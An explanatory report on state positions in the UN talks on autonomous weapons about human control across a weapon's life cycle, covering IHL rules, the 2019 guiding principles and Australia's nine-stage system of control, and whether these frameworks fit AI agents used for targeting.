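# Human control over the life cycle of a weapon: state positions in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and whether they fit general-purpose AI agents

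## Human control in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and for much of that time they have argued about what people must still do when a machine selects the target. Campaigners and a number of governments want a person to control each attack. Several military powers answer that people control a weapon when they design it, test it, check its legality, train its crews and write their orders. On this view, control can be spread over the weapon's life cycle, which runs from the decision to acquire it to its retirement, and nobody has to exercise it at the moment of attack.

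### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can stop an agreement, as ABC News explains in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Even the number of meeting days requires consensus. In 2019 almost every party wanted thirty days of meetings over the following two years, but Russia alone held out for twenty. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the parties ended up with ten days for 2020 and between ten and twenty for 2021.

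After three informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the "GGE on LAWS", or "the Group"), which first met in November 2017. Every party may attend, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists non-party states, international organisations and campaign groups among those who may take part. At first the Group's task was only to explore possible recommendations. In 2023 the parties gave it the task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. The Group adopted its report in September 2026, and in November the parties extended the talks to 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules.

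### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies whatever technology an army uses. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group's December working draft, the delegations provisionally agreed that IHL's obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

Three of its rules come up often in the talks. Under distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. They may strike an army's air-defence radar, but not a radar that serves only civilian flights. Under proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. For example, destroying one radar does not justify collapsing a block of flats full of people. Under precautions, they must take constant care to spare civilians, so an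 officer who learns that a school bus has stopped beside the radar must suspend or cancel the strike if the expected harm would now be excessive.

Much of this depends on forecasts. An attacker has to judge what a weapon will probably do, and the law does not require the forecast to come true. But the longer the gap between the forecast and the explosion, the more can change, and autonomous weapons can make that gap long.

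Legal review comes long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own review, at its own discretion. States outside the protocol do not have this treaty duty. Turkey, one of these states, said for the record at the end of the Group's last session that it would review weapons in accordance with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

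How far reviews can be relied on is disputed. In 2019, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report, Austria doubted that reviews alone would suffice, and a panel of scientists warned that functions that depend on machine learning are hard to review at all. Under the Group's draft of December 2025, states should also review any later modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects its users can anticipate. For a weapon whose software changes often, these later reviews could matter more than the original one.

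### A weapon that chooses after launch

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, illustrates the dispute over human control. It is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a radar to strike. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists it among mobile weapons already in service that don't need a human to approve specific targets.

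Before launch, people choose the area and length of the patrol and load the radar signals that the munition should treat as hostile. They also have to judge that anything emitting such a signal, in that place and during those hours, will be a lawful target without too many civilians close by. After launch, the munition's software detects signals, chooses which emitter to attack and when, and steers the munition into it, without anyone needing to have looked at that particular radar.

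On the last day of the September 2026 session, the Group's Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, distinguished between two ways planners can specify targets. They can pick out a particular group, such as one formation they have identified, or they can name only a class of targets and leave the system to determine which members to strike. The Harpy's planners name only a class. The Chair said that doing so does not exclude a system from the Group's description of an autonomous weapon.

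In 2014, UNIDIR recorded two views of what it means for humans to control an attack. Some people think an operator must monitor the system and make every critical decision, especially the decision to attack a given target. Others think designers can build enough control into a weapon by making it reliable and predictable, without a person in the loop for each attack.

Twelve years later the disagreement had narrowed. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial, machine-made transcript of one afternoon of that same last session. In it, even Norway and Pakistan, which wanted strong wording on the human role, accepted that control need not be constant or direct. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the Geneva Conventions, agreed. In its view, IHL requires people to control the weapon's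 effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself.

States still disagreed over Ireland's proposal that people must judge whether the use of the weapon was lawful and keep the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this contradicted the notion of autonomy, and that a person could hardly intervene in an air-defence system with seconds to stop an incoming threat. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, but added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could still abort an attack. Israel went further, arguing that people can exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, and that IHL does not require a human determination for each use.

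Norway replied that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care calls for reassessment as circumstances change. It did not read the Irish wording as a demand for constant direct control, but said that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the outcome to the system at that point. Pakistan worried that a commander could meet the requirement by predicting in good faith that a weapon would comply with IHL, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act.

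If refugees stop to rest beside the radar an hour after the Harpy's launch, the planners may already have done everything that control requires under Israel's account. Norway's account may require somebody to make a fresh judgement and be able to act on it, but nobody can act on it if the munition takes no orders after launch. The sensible response would be to plan shorter patrols over emptier ground, so that a fresh judgement is unlikely to be needed. Norway's stricter reading therefore still allows people to exercise control in advance, but limits how far in advance and over how much ground.

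### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

Governments have had to define their positions in relation to the phrase "meaningful human control". It comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews. The group was responding to a 2011 doctrine note in which the UK Ministry of Defence said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the controlling system could be shown to assess the IHL principles appropriately.

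Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and named three minimum requirements:

- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, about the weapon's effects there, and about why any specific object has come up as a target.
- A person must start the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

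The group did not think it was enough for people to set mission parameters, which are advance limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks. It argued that nobody imagines an autonomous weapon without some such limits, so their existence is little evidence of human control. This argument rested on its view that the law requires a moral judgement about when civilian harm becomes excessive, because no formula can determine that point. In the group's view, the ministry had mistaken this judgement for a hard software problem. Article 36 (2015) later stated more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer indicates that they should.

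The word "attack" is the weak point because it is unclear where one attack ends and another begins. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about target, context and effects. A single Harpy over a small patch of desert would arguably stay within one attack, though it would still fail the demand for information about the specific object. Fifty of them over a province for a day would fail both tests. The phrase "over individual attacks" gives little guidance on cases between these two. UNIDIR noticed within a year or so that people were dropping those words as the term spread, so listeners could no longer tell whether the speaker meant control of the weapon, of its critical functions or of each strike. The UNIDIR paper also cites the analyst Paul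 Scharre, who found that large numbers of existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards.

The ICRC has kept the phrase, which appears in the title of its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments in 2019 preferred plain "human control". Australia and the United States objected that "control" can mean different, even contradictory, things, and the Group removed it as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at American insistence. The United States uses "human judgement" instead. A Pentagon directive had already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in November 2012, five months before Article 36 published its paper, so the term was not a reply to the campaigners. The United Kingdom settled in 2022 on "context-appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed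 this as an admission that a limit exists, but complained that it lacked detail.

The Group's compromise was "human judgement and control", which its drafts long qualified as "context-appropriate", but states that use the same phrase don't necessarily share a position. By September 2026 delegations were arguing over the order of the words. Israel and the United Kingdom supported "control and human judgement". Israel argued that the older order encourages people to read the phrase as ongoing control over a weapon in operation. Norway, Pakistan and China preferred the older order, and Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it might come to mean a machine controlling itself. Russia is willing to speak of human control, but according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, its delegate said that states should decide its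 forms and methods for themselves.

### From a general-purpose model to an agent

Unlike the Harpy, which does one job, a general-purpose model of the kind behind commercial chatbots has no job fixed in advance. A civilian firm, the developer, trains it on huge quantities of text, code and images, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The result is a very large file of numbers, which the developer replaces from time to time with a new version that may behave differently. Customers can send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, in which case someone other than the customer may be able to change the model or cut off access. Or they can run a copy on their own machines, which stays the same until somebody alters or replaces it. The model by itself only produces output. It becomes an agent when an integrator, meaning a contractor or a military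 unit, writes standing instructions for it and connects it to tools such as a map database, a drone's camera feed, or the software that assigns aircraft to missions. The agent then works in a loop. The model proposes a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. This may repeat hundreds of times with nobody reading the steps as they happen.

Armed forces already use commercial models. An agent that gives an officer a list of suggested targets is not an autonomous weapon under the Group's description, since a person still has to select and engage the targets. An agent that can select and engage targets through its own tools does fit the description. In that case, a single organization no longer handles every stage of the life cycle. The people who load the Harpy's signal library work for the force that fires it, whereas the people who train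 a general-purpose model may not know what the mission is, or even that there is one.

Five texts include the idea that people can exercise control across a weapon's life cycle. In 2019, the CCW parties adopted a guiding principle on human-machine interaction, and Australia presented its "system of control" to the Group. Britain set out its policy of context-appropriate human involvement in 2022, and the United States issued its Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. The most recent text is the Group's consensus report of September 2026.

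## The 2019 guiding principle on human-machine interaction over a weapon's life cycle

The idea that people can control a weapon at many stages first appeared in the Group's texts as a diagram. In April 2018 the then Chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, showed delegates a slide with four areas where people interact with weapons. These were research and development; testing and review; deployment and command; and the weapon's use and the chance to abort it. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) calls this the "sunrise" slide and its areas "touch points". Some delegations asked to add an earlier stage, when governments set policy or decide to buy a weapon, and a later one, when they assess what it did.

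By the end of the August session the slide had six stages. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) numbers them from zero, and Gill's own summary in its annex describes what people do at most of them:

- Stage 0, political direction. Before development starts, governments set national policy on weapons and decide what to procure.
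- Stage 1, research and development. Programmers write the algorithms, specialists train the software and engineers fit it to the hardware. Their design has to leave an operator able to exercise control later.
- Stage 2, testing, evaluation and certification. The state demonstrates that its forces can use the weapon within IHL.
- Stage 3, deployment, training, command and control. Crews learn the system, and people set and change its mission.
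- Stage 4, use and abort. Military personnel activate the weapon, monitor it and, on some delegations' view, keep the option to override it.
- Stage 5, post-use assessment. People establish who answers for what happened, which may require the weapon to keep records that others can audit.

Delegations never fully agreed on where legal review belongs in the life cycle. The April slide listed it with testing, while some delegations in August counted it as part of research and development. The timing matters because lawyers who join during design can still change the design, but after testing they can do little except approve, restrict or reject the weapon. The slide also noted that national rules could cover every stage, but international or industry rules might cover only some.

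An anti-tank artillery system that delegates discussed that year shows how unevenly human control can be spread across the stages. Its warhead carries two metal slugs, each with heat and radar sensors that scan an area 200 metres across. The only human control during use is the selection of the target area. The warhead activates if the sensors detect a target and destroys itself if they don't. Nobody can abort the attack once the submunitions are on their way, so stage 4 can consist of use without any possibility of abort. Even so, the system had passed legal reviews in two states and had been in service for fifteen years.

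### From ten principles to eleven

The 2018 report also contained ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 a new Chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, looked for ways to add to them. According to the UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), his paper for an informal meeting in May arranged draft conclusions under the existing principles, and his paper for June offered some of them as possible new principles. The Group accepted one, which became principle (c), and dropped the word "possible". The parties to the convention adopted all eleven that November. In summary:

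- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous weapons.
- (b) People must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should consider this across the entire life cycle.
- (c) Human-machine interaction should secure compliance with the law.
- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible human chain of command.
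- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, in accordance with their existing obligations.
- (f) Developers and buyers should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology might help to uphold IHL.
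- (i) Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.
- (j) The talks should not hamper peaceful uses of it.
- (k) The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue.

The opening paragraph affirms the principles without prejudice to later discussions and presents them as guidance for the Group's further work. Any commitment in them is therefore political. France and Germany, which had promised to work for a political declaration, later presented the same text as one. Richard Moyes's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (Article 36, 2019) points out that this let them say they had kept their promise without changing the text.

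### Principle (c), clause by clause

The principle is about "human-machine interaction". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin trace this wording to the 2018 stages, which many states cited while the United States was getting "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase. Interaction is a weaker notion than control or judgement. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes it recommends, exercising little if any judgement. That operator is still interacting with the machine, so the word "interaction" alone excludes almost nothing.

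Under the principle, interaction "may take various forms", which commits a state to nothing. A government may count writing software, loading a target library, training a crew or watching a screen as interaction. The clause leaves open whether any one of these is essential. Live supervision was the obvious candidate, and delegations disagreed about it throughout 2019. Some pointed out that many existing weapons don't allow it, and the anti-tank round is one of them.

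The same "may" governs the next clause, which places the interaction at "various stages of the life cycle". Delegates already had the six stages from 2018, but the principle doesn't name them. It also doesn't require interaction at every stage, or at stage 4 in particular. On a literal reading, a state could satisfy this clause with interaction at two stages that both end before anybody activates the weapon. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that states agreed that interaction could be spread out, but not on the type and degree of control that each stage needs. The life-cycle duties in the Group's 2026 report came seven years later.

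The principle's only real demand is that the interaction "should ensure" that the potential use of these weapons complies with international law, and IHL in particular. "Ensure" refers to a result, so a long list of human activities does not satisfy it if the weapon's use would still be unlawful. But "should" is weaker than the "must" in the principles on responsibility, accountability and legal review. A state could also read "potential" use as what the weapon could lawfully do, which a review can determine in advance, rather than what it does in a given attack.

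The clause is close to circular as a standard. It calls for as much human-machine interaction as the law requires, and states were already arguing about how much that is. Estonia (2019) told the Group that no discrete rule of international law calls for human control. It considered control a practical means of complying with the law, so people need only as much control as compliance takes. According to *Convergence?* (Kayser and Beck, 2019), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Austria held that proportionality requires a distinctively human judgement and that states must assess compliance in the light of concrete circumstances. Both countries could support principle (c) without changing their positions.

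Under the second sentence, states should consider several factors when deciding the "quality and extent" of the interaction, including the "operational context" and the features and abilities of "the weapons system as a whole". The last phrase is useful because it means that nobody should assess the targeting software by itself. The sensors, the warhead, the data link and the time the weapon can stay in the air all affect how much a person needs to do. For example, a search area 200 metres across may make up for the artillery round's lack of an abort function. However, the sentence is only a request that states consider these factors. It doesn't rank them or identify any context in which the human role must grow.

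Article 36 reasoned that if context bears on the interaction, at least some of the interaction should presumably happen when people can consider that context. This would bring back a requirement for interaction at or near the time of use. But Article 36 also conceded that "operational context" could mean one specific operation or something as broad as use at sea. Moyes thought the paragraph was a useful addition, though only as a placeholder for more substantial work.

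### Responsibility and legal review

Principles (b) and (e) supply some of what (c) lacks. Principle (b) prevents a state from blaming the machine and extends responsibility over the whole life cycle. But it concerns who answers for a decision, and a person can answer for something he had little power to influence. Moyes raises this case in his comments on principle (d). If an institution authorised a system with too much scope for action, its commander would be accountable through the chain of command without being reasonably responsible for what the system did. Principle (c) ought to prevent this by requiring enough interaction, but only if the interaction includes that commander.

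The legal review in principle (e) is the firmest checkpoint in the life cycle. Reviewers can refuse a weapon, or approve it only for certain targets and places. The principle adds little for states outside Additional Protocol I, because it refers back to obligations that states already have. Estonia's statement distinguishes the review from the assessment made in combat. Before deployment, the state must establish that an operator can use the weapon lawfully. During hostilities, commanders and operators may rely on the weapon only if they are confident that it won't lead to breaches, given its features and the situation at the time. Their own duty of precaution requires this second assessment, however good the review was.

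### Can early control replace judgement in the attack?

The main objection to the life-cycle approach is that nothing people do at the design stage can replace a judgement about a particular attack. Critics have given different reasons for this, some stronger than others.

The strongest argument is about information. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, starts from the fact that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so whoever activates it doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The legal protection of people and objects can also change quickly, as when fighters start or stop using a civilian vehicle. A target profile based on heat, weight or radar signature doesn't capture such changes. A designer can't know these facts years ahead,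 so someone has to take account of them closer to the time of use. The study concludes that human involvement in earlier decisions "cannot be a substitute for control measures implemented at the point of use".

It also criticises the way delegates had been using the 2018 stages, as a linear process in which each stage deserves equal weight. On its account the reasoning should run backwards. One first asks what users need in order to make lawful and ethical decisions in a specific attack, and the answer then determines what designers, testers and reviewers have to provide. Users need reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in that environment, and they need to exercise their own judgement and intent over the use of force. The study sorts the means into three types:

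- limits on the weapon itself, such as its target types, range, duration and fail-safes
- control of the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area
- interaction during use, so that people can supervise and intervene.

Two years later, UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces* (2022) described these types of control as widely accepted practical limits on autonomous weapons.

The study counts the people who plan an attack among the weapon's users, along with those who decide on it and carry it out. Planners can apply the first two types of control before anyone activates the weapon. So the argument shows that somebody who knows the circumstances of the attack has to make a judgement about it. Campaigners sometimes want it to support more, but it doesn't establish that this person must approve each target or keep watching until impact.

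Amoroso and Tamburrini do want something close to that. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accept that training and design matter. Crews should know where the system is likely to fail, and the system should give them information they can understand and reasons for what it proposes. But these measures are no "panacea", they argue, because some decisions belong to human beings alone. Human control has to catch malfunctions before they kill civilians and make it possible to hold someone responsible. It also has to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. They propose five levels of control, with any departure from the top two requiring international agreement:

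| Level | Who does what | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects and engages the target | Everywhere |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Planned strikes on known objectives, or places without civilians |
| L4 | Software selects and engages, and a supervisor can abort | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles, for example against missiles |
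| L5 | Software selects and attacks on goals that people set beforehand | Nowhere |

They direct much of their criticism at the Dutch government's "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. They grant that this may work for objectives that planners already know about and can map, but argue that it helps much less with targets of opportunity. If civilians are in the area, the state has a duty of care towards them but no agent who can still influence events.

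Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted to avoid rules so strict that they would ban weapons whose lawfulness nobody has disputed. Under their scheme, though, the anti-tank round appears to sit at L5, since a person picks an area and the software does the rest. One could reply that picking such a small area amounts to picking the target, which would move the round up the scale. But that reply depends on the size of the area and the length of the search, and planners control both in advance. That leaves the claim about moral agency, which would hold even if the planners' forecast were perfect, because it concerns who decides and not how well. Those who accept it have a reason to reject L5 altogether. The American delegation didn't accept it, and argued that using a technology that protects civilians better is likely to be more ethical than not using it.

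Estonia and Finland took a middle position in a joint 2018 paper. As Amoroso and Tamburrini quote it, "the most critical point" is the final interaction between a person and the weapon system before the system delivers force. This idea is attractive because every weapon has such a moment, so one can always ask who was there and what that person knew. But the moment may come early. For the Harpy, it could be the launch, hours before the strike. Estonia did not oppose spreading control across the life cycle, however. In March 2019 it praised Australia's "system of control" and said that human interventions must together, rather than individually, amount to the control that the law requires. Bulgaria similarly favored human control over the whole life cycle, but "primarily over the use of force".

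### The reply from states

The United States gave the fullest reply in August 2018, before most of these criticisms appeared. Its paper recommends considering all the touchpoints together, because a problem at one stage may be solved at another. For example, a research laboratory might fix a fault that crews discover in use, and new rules of engagement might deal with one that engineers find in development. The paper cites studies of Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft. Those studies found that such failures often come from operator error and that better training could prevent them.

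American policy also requires engineers to prepare for a commander's decision becoming outdated. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagement within the time its commander intended, or stop or ask for new instructions. If the parties agree a ceasefire after a commander has authorised a strike, the United States would regard hitting the authorised target as an unintended engagement. A commander can rely on this time limit only if someone built it into the weapon at stage 1.

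Staffing is another example. Boulanin and colleagues cite work by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke on how many people it takes to run unmanned vehicles safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need five people. An army that has trained only one operator can't make up the shortfall during an attack, however conscientious that operator is. So the states are right that earlier choices limit what later control can achieve. Their critics mostly agree. According to UNIDIR's *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), most parties to the debate think that human involvement should be more than a chance to abort at the last moment.

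But this doesn't mean that good early work can replace the later judgement. Suppose engineers put the anti-tank round's sensors on a munition that patrols a province for six hours. The programmers, the sensors' test results and the reviewing lawyers could all be the same as before. But a person would now have to judge a whole province over six hours, rather than a small patch of ground shortly before the sensors scan it. Engineers could make that judgement easier by capping the patrol time, and reviewers could do so by approving the munition only for empty desert, but someone would still have to make it.

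A separate complaint is that spreading control over a long life cycle dilutes responsibility. Moyes feared that responsibility and accountability would be distributed so widely "that neither really fall anywhere at all". He thought papers by the United Kingdom and Australia were heading that way, towards a set of bureaucratic mechanisms that their governments declare effective. In his summary in the Group's 2018 report, Gill had already argued that spreading control does not dilute responsibility, because accountability runs through every touchpoint.

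That is more of an aspiration than an argument. Accountability can continue through the life cycle if someone at each stage has a definite duty and people at later stages can find out whether it was carried out. Neither the six stages nor principle (c) assigns such duties, so Moyes's fear was reasonable, although it doesn't show that a state that assigned them clearly would fail. Delegates had also noticed two places where accountability might be lost. In April 2018, one comment to an expert panel was that armed forces were adapting civilian technology, and that the military personnel who did so would have to be accountable. In the same exchange, delegations asked whether a self-learning system would need a new legal review every time it changed itself. The 2018 report called for review of modifications that significantly change how forces use an existing weapon, but principle (e) mentions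 only new weapons.

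## Australia's system of control

In March 2019 Australia gave the Group a more detailed scheme than Gill's six stages. Its working paper (CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.2) sets out a "system of control", nine linked stages through which the Australian Defence Force (ADF) controls any use of force, and applies it to autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that the delegation described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls on how people design, develop, train with and use a weapon.

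The paper also had a diplomatic purpose. The Australian Defence Force's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes it as the second of two papers. The first, from 2018, explained how Australia carries out legal reviews, and both attempt to show that existing IHL is enough to regulate current and envisaged weapons. In November 2018 Australia had told the CCW parties, in the Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018), that a ban was premature and that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems had no military utility. It also asked for talks that paid more attention to how modern armed forces exercise control. So the 2019 paper partly describes Australian practice and partly argues against a new treaty. Even if the description is accurate, the argument could fail, because a country that controls its own weapons well may want rules for countries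 that don't.

### One aircraft, nine stages

A notional armed aircraft in the ADF concept helps illustrate the stages. It sets its own course within its area of operations. Its software uses a preloaded intelligence database to sort whatever the sensors detect. The aircraft prepares its weapons, but an operator must confirm each engagement. If the aircraft loses the radio link, it doesn't fire.

The concept calls this "human in the loop". The other levels are full human control; "human on the loop", where a person may step in to stop or change the system's actions; and "human starts the loop", where a person sets the parameters and activates a system that then needs no further human involvement. If the air force moved the aircraft's weapons to this last level and sent it to hunt enemy warships, the aircraft would be an autonomous weapon.

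Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, list the titles of the nine stages. Lauren Sanders, in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024), describes the main instruments. She is a legal researcher who served in the Australian Army for several decades as a signals and legal officer. With invented details for the aircraft, the stages might run like this:

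- Stage 1, legal and policy framework. Ministers set priorities in defence white papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies, which guide the armed forces on what to acquire and in what broad settings to use it. Here they approve an uncrewed aircraft for attacking warships at sea. Using it over a city would need a new decision from them.
- Stage 2, design and development. Engineers gather data on the ships and waters that the aircraft will encounter, and they have to plan for this before the purchase. They also program it to hold fire outside a set area, or when it detects another vessel close enough to the target for the missile to harm it.
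- Stage 3, testing, evaluation and review. Testers measure how reliably the software tells a warship from a tanker. Lawyers use the results in the Article 36 review, and approve the aircraft for the open sea but not for ports, where it made too many errors.
- Stage 4, acceptance, training and certification. The air force takes the aircraft into service and writes the lawyers' restriction into its manuals. Instructors teach crews where the software tends to fail, and only certified crews may launch it.
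- Stage 5, pre-deployment selection. Officers planning an operation choose which weapons to send. If the fighting will be around a harbour, they have to leave this one behind.
- Stage 6, weapon use parameters. Commanders set the mission parameters. They allow three classes of warship, a square of sea 40 kilometres on each side, two hours of flight and at most two attacks.
- Stage 7, pre-deployment certification and training. Crews rehearse with those parameters and add local ferries and fishing boats to the database. If the software keeps confusing one of the ferries with a patrol ship, commanders have to take patrol ships off the target list.
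- Stage 8, strategic and military controls for the use of force. Rules of engagement lay down when the commander may use force, and a targeting directive lays down against what and on whose authority. The commander checks the latest intelligence on shipping in the square, applies distinction, proportionality and precautions, and decides whether to launch.
- Stage 9, after-action evaluation. Staff compare the aircraft's records with what it actually hit. Engineers may then have to fix a fault, lawyers may reopen the review, and ministers may withdraw the weapon.

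If the system works as intended, limits can only tighten from one stage to the next. A commander at stage 8 can forbid something that the lawyers allowed at stage 3, but can't allow something they forbade. The whole sequence may take decades, and only the people at stage 8 can know which ships are in the square on the day, so they make the judgement about the particular attack.

Australia's list has no counterpart to Gill's "use and abort" stage. It goes straight from controls on the use of force (stage 8) to evaluation. As part of stage 8, a commander could still order a crew to watch the aircraft and recall it.

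### When control ends at launch

Sanders illustrates the system with a soldier firing a rifle. Even this simple decision depends on controls that other people applied earlier. The government directed the army to acquire that rifle. Others checked that its performance is as expected and meets legal standards. The soldier knows how to operate the rifle, knows its limits, and has orders about when and how to fire.

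The rifle example shows that the moment of firing is never the only point of control. But the soldier still sees the person in the sights and can decide not to shoot, whereas nobody does this for the aircraft. The example is therefore good evidence that early controls are necessary, but it does little to show that they are sufficient.

Sanders says explicitly that, on her reading of the 2019 paper, the right design choices and deployment controls could let a fully autonomous system carry out lethal strikes in full compliance with the law "without human intervention past the decision to deploy the system". She doesn't assume that the software could weigh military advantage against civilian harm, since the value of a strike changes with time, place and the military situation. She proposes that people build or deploy the weapon so that it cannot strike when these factors can't be adequately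 assessed.

In the aircraft's case, the commander might decide before launch that sinking one of the listed warships is worth a missile if no other vessel is nearby. The commander has then made the proportionality judgement, and the software only has to check whether its conditions hold. This is reasonable over an empty sea, but it depends on how reliable the check is. If the software misses a fishing boat hidden behind the warship, the aircraft fires anyway, so the commander needs to know how often such misses happen, which testers must have measured beforehand. A warship may also surrender during the flight. If engineers haven't designed the software to recognise a surrender, the commander can only reduce the risk of attacking a surrendered ship by keeping the flight short.

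In the 2019 paper, people impose controls on a weapon through law, policy, engineering and professional training. The Australian Defence Force concept instead distinguishes command from control. Humans command, which means determining what forces should accomplish, but a machine can exercise control, which means determining how they do it. Pakistan's objection in 2026 to "control" without "human" in front of it therefore had some basis, because at least one military had already used the word for something a machine can do, though under a human commander.

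### A structure without standards

Sanders's main complaint is that the system lacks standards. Governments have published many principles for responsible military AI, and engineers have written technical standards for measuring performance, but someone still has to decide what performance the law requires. Australia's nine stages indicate where such decisions belong, but on her account a tester could not learn from the 2019 paper how accurate the aircraft must be.

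She compares the review of an autonomous weapon with that of a bullet. To assess a bullet, reviewers can ask how often it strikes its target at a given distance. For the aircraft, they must ask whether the software correctly turns sensor data into a target category, and whether it aborts when other objects enter the area the missile would damage. Each function can fail in its own way. No failure rate is lawful or unlawful in itself, so the state must make a policy decision about what rate it will accept. It must also decide which legal judgements depend so heavily on context that no algorithm can make them, and which people have to make in real time.

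Standards also have to fit together across stages. Suppose testers accept that the software mistakes one civilian ship in a hundred for a warship, because they expect it to examine only a few ships on each flight. If planners then send it over a shipping lane where it will examine 500 civilian ships, it will make about five mistakes on average, even if the testers and planners each followed their own rules. Sanders therefore wants the state to work out how each accepted risk adds to the overall risk. She also expects that rules of engagement and targeting directives will need more detail than they do for weapons without AI, so that limits set at an early stage still bind the people who use the weapon.

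The ADF concept describes a related problem with testing. Australian forces currently treat a system as either trusted or not, which doesn't suit software whose performance changes during operation. The concept therefore treats trustworthiness as a spectrum, which commanders use to decide whether they can rely on a system in a given situation. This is more realistic, but commanders still need to know what level of trustworthiness is acceptable.

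Sanders also worries that forces will adopt the system in name only. The nine stages largely describe how a modern military already buys weapons and regulates force. This makes them easy to understand and comply with, but a defence ministry could also relabel its existing procedures and change nothing. She warns of "facile" adoption if nobody devotes resources to the particular problems of autonomy or assesses how the whole system handles them. Moyes had feared much the same. Unless Australia publishes more about its reviews, outsiders can't find out whether any of the stages has ever led it to restrict or reject an autonomous weapon.

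### Who answers for the whole

The third risk is that responsibility spreads across the stages until nobody holds it. Sanders notes that when a system fails, people at each stage may assume that legal compliance was someone else's job. Suppose the aircraft sinks a ferry. The engineers could truthfully say that lawyers approved their design, the lawyers that they relied on the testers, and the testers that they never expected planners to choose a shipping lane.

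Devitt and Copeland describe the opposite danger, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the human operator is blamed rather than the larger system they worked in. They suggest that defence officials study how civilian courts have dealt with such cases, including that of the test driver in an accident involving an automated Uber vehicle. The commander who launched the aircraft is an obvious candidate for such blame, because the final order is signed and the earlier assumptions may not be. Poor records of who decided what could therefore lead an inquiry to blame nobody or to blame the wrong person.

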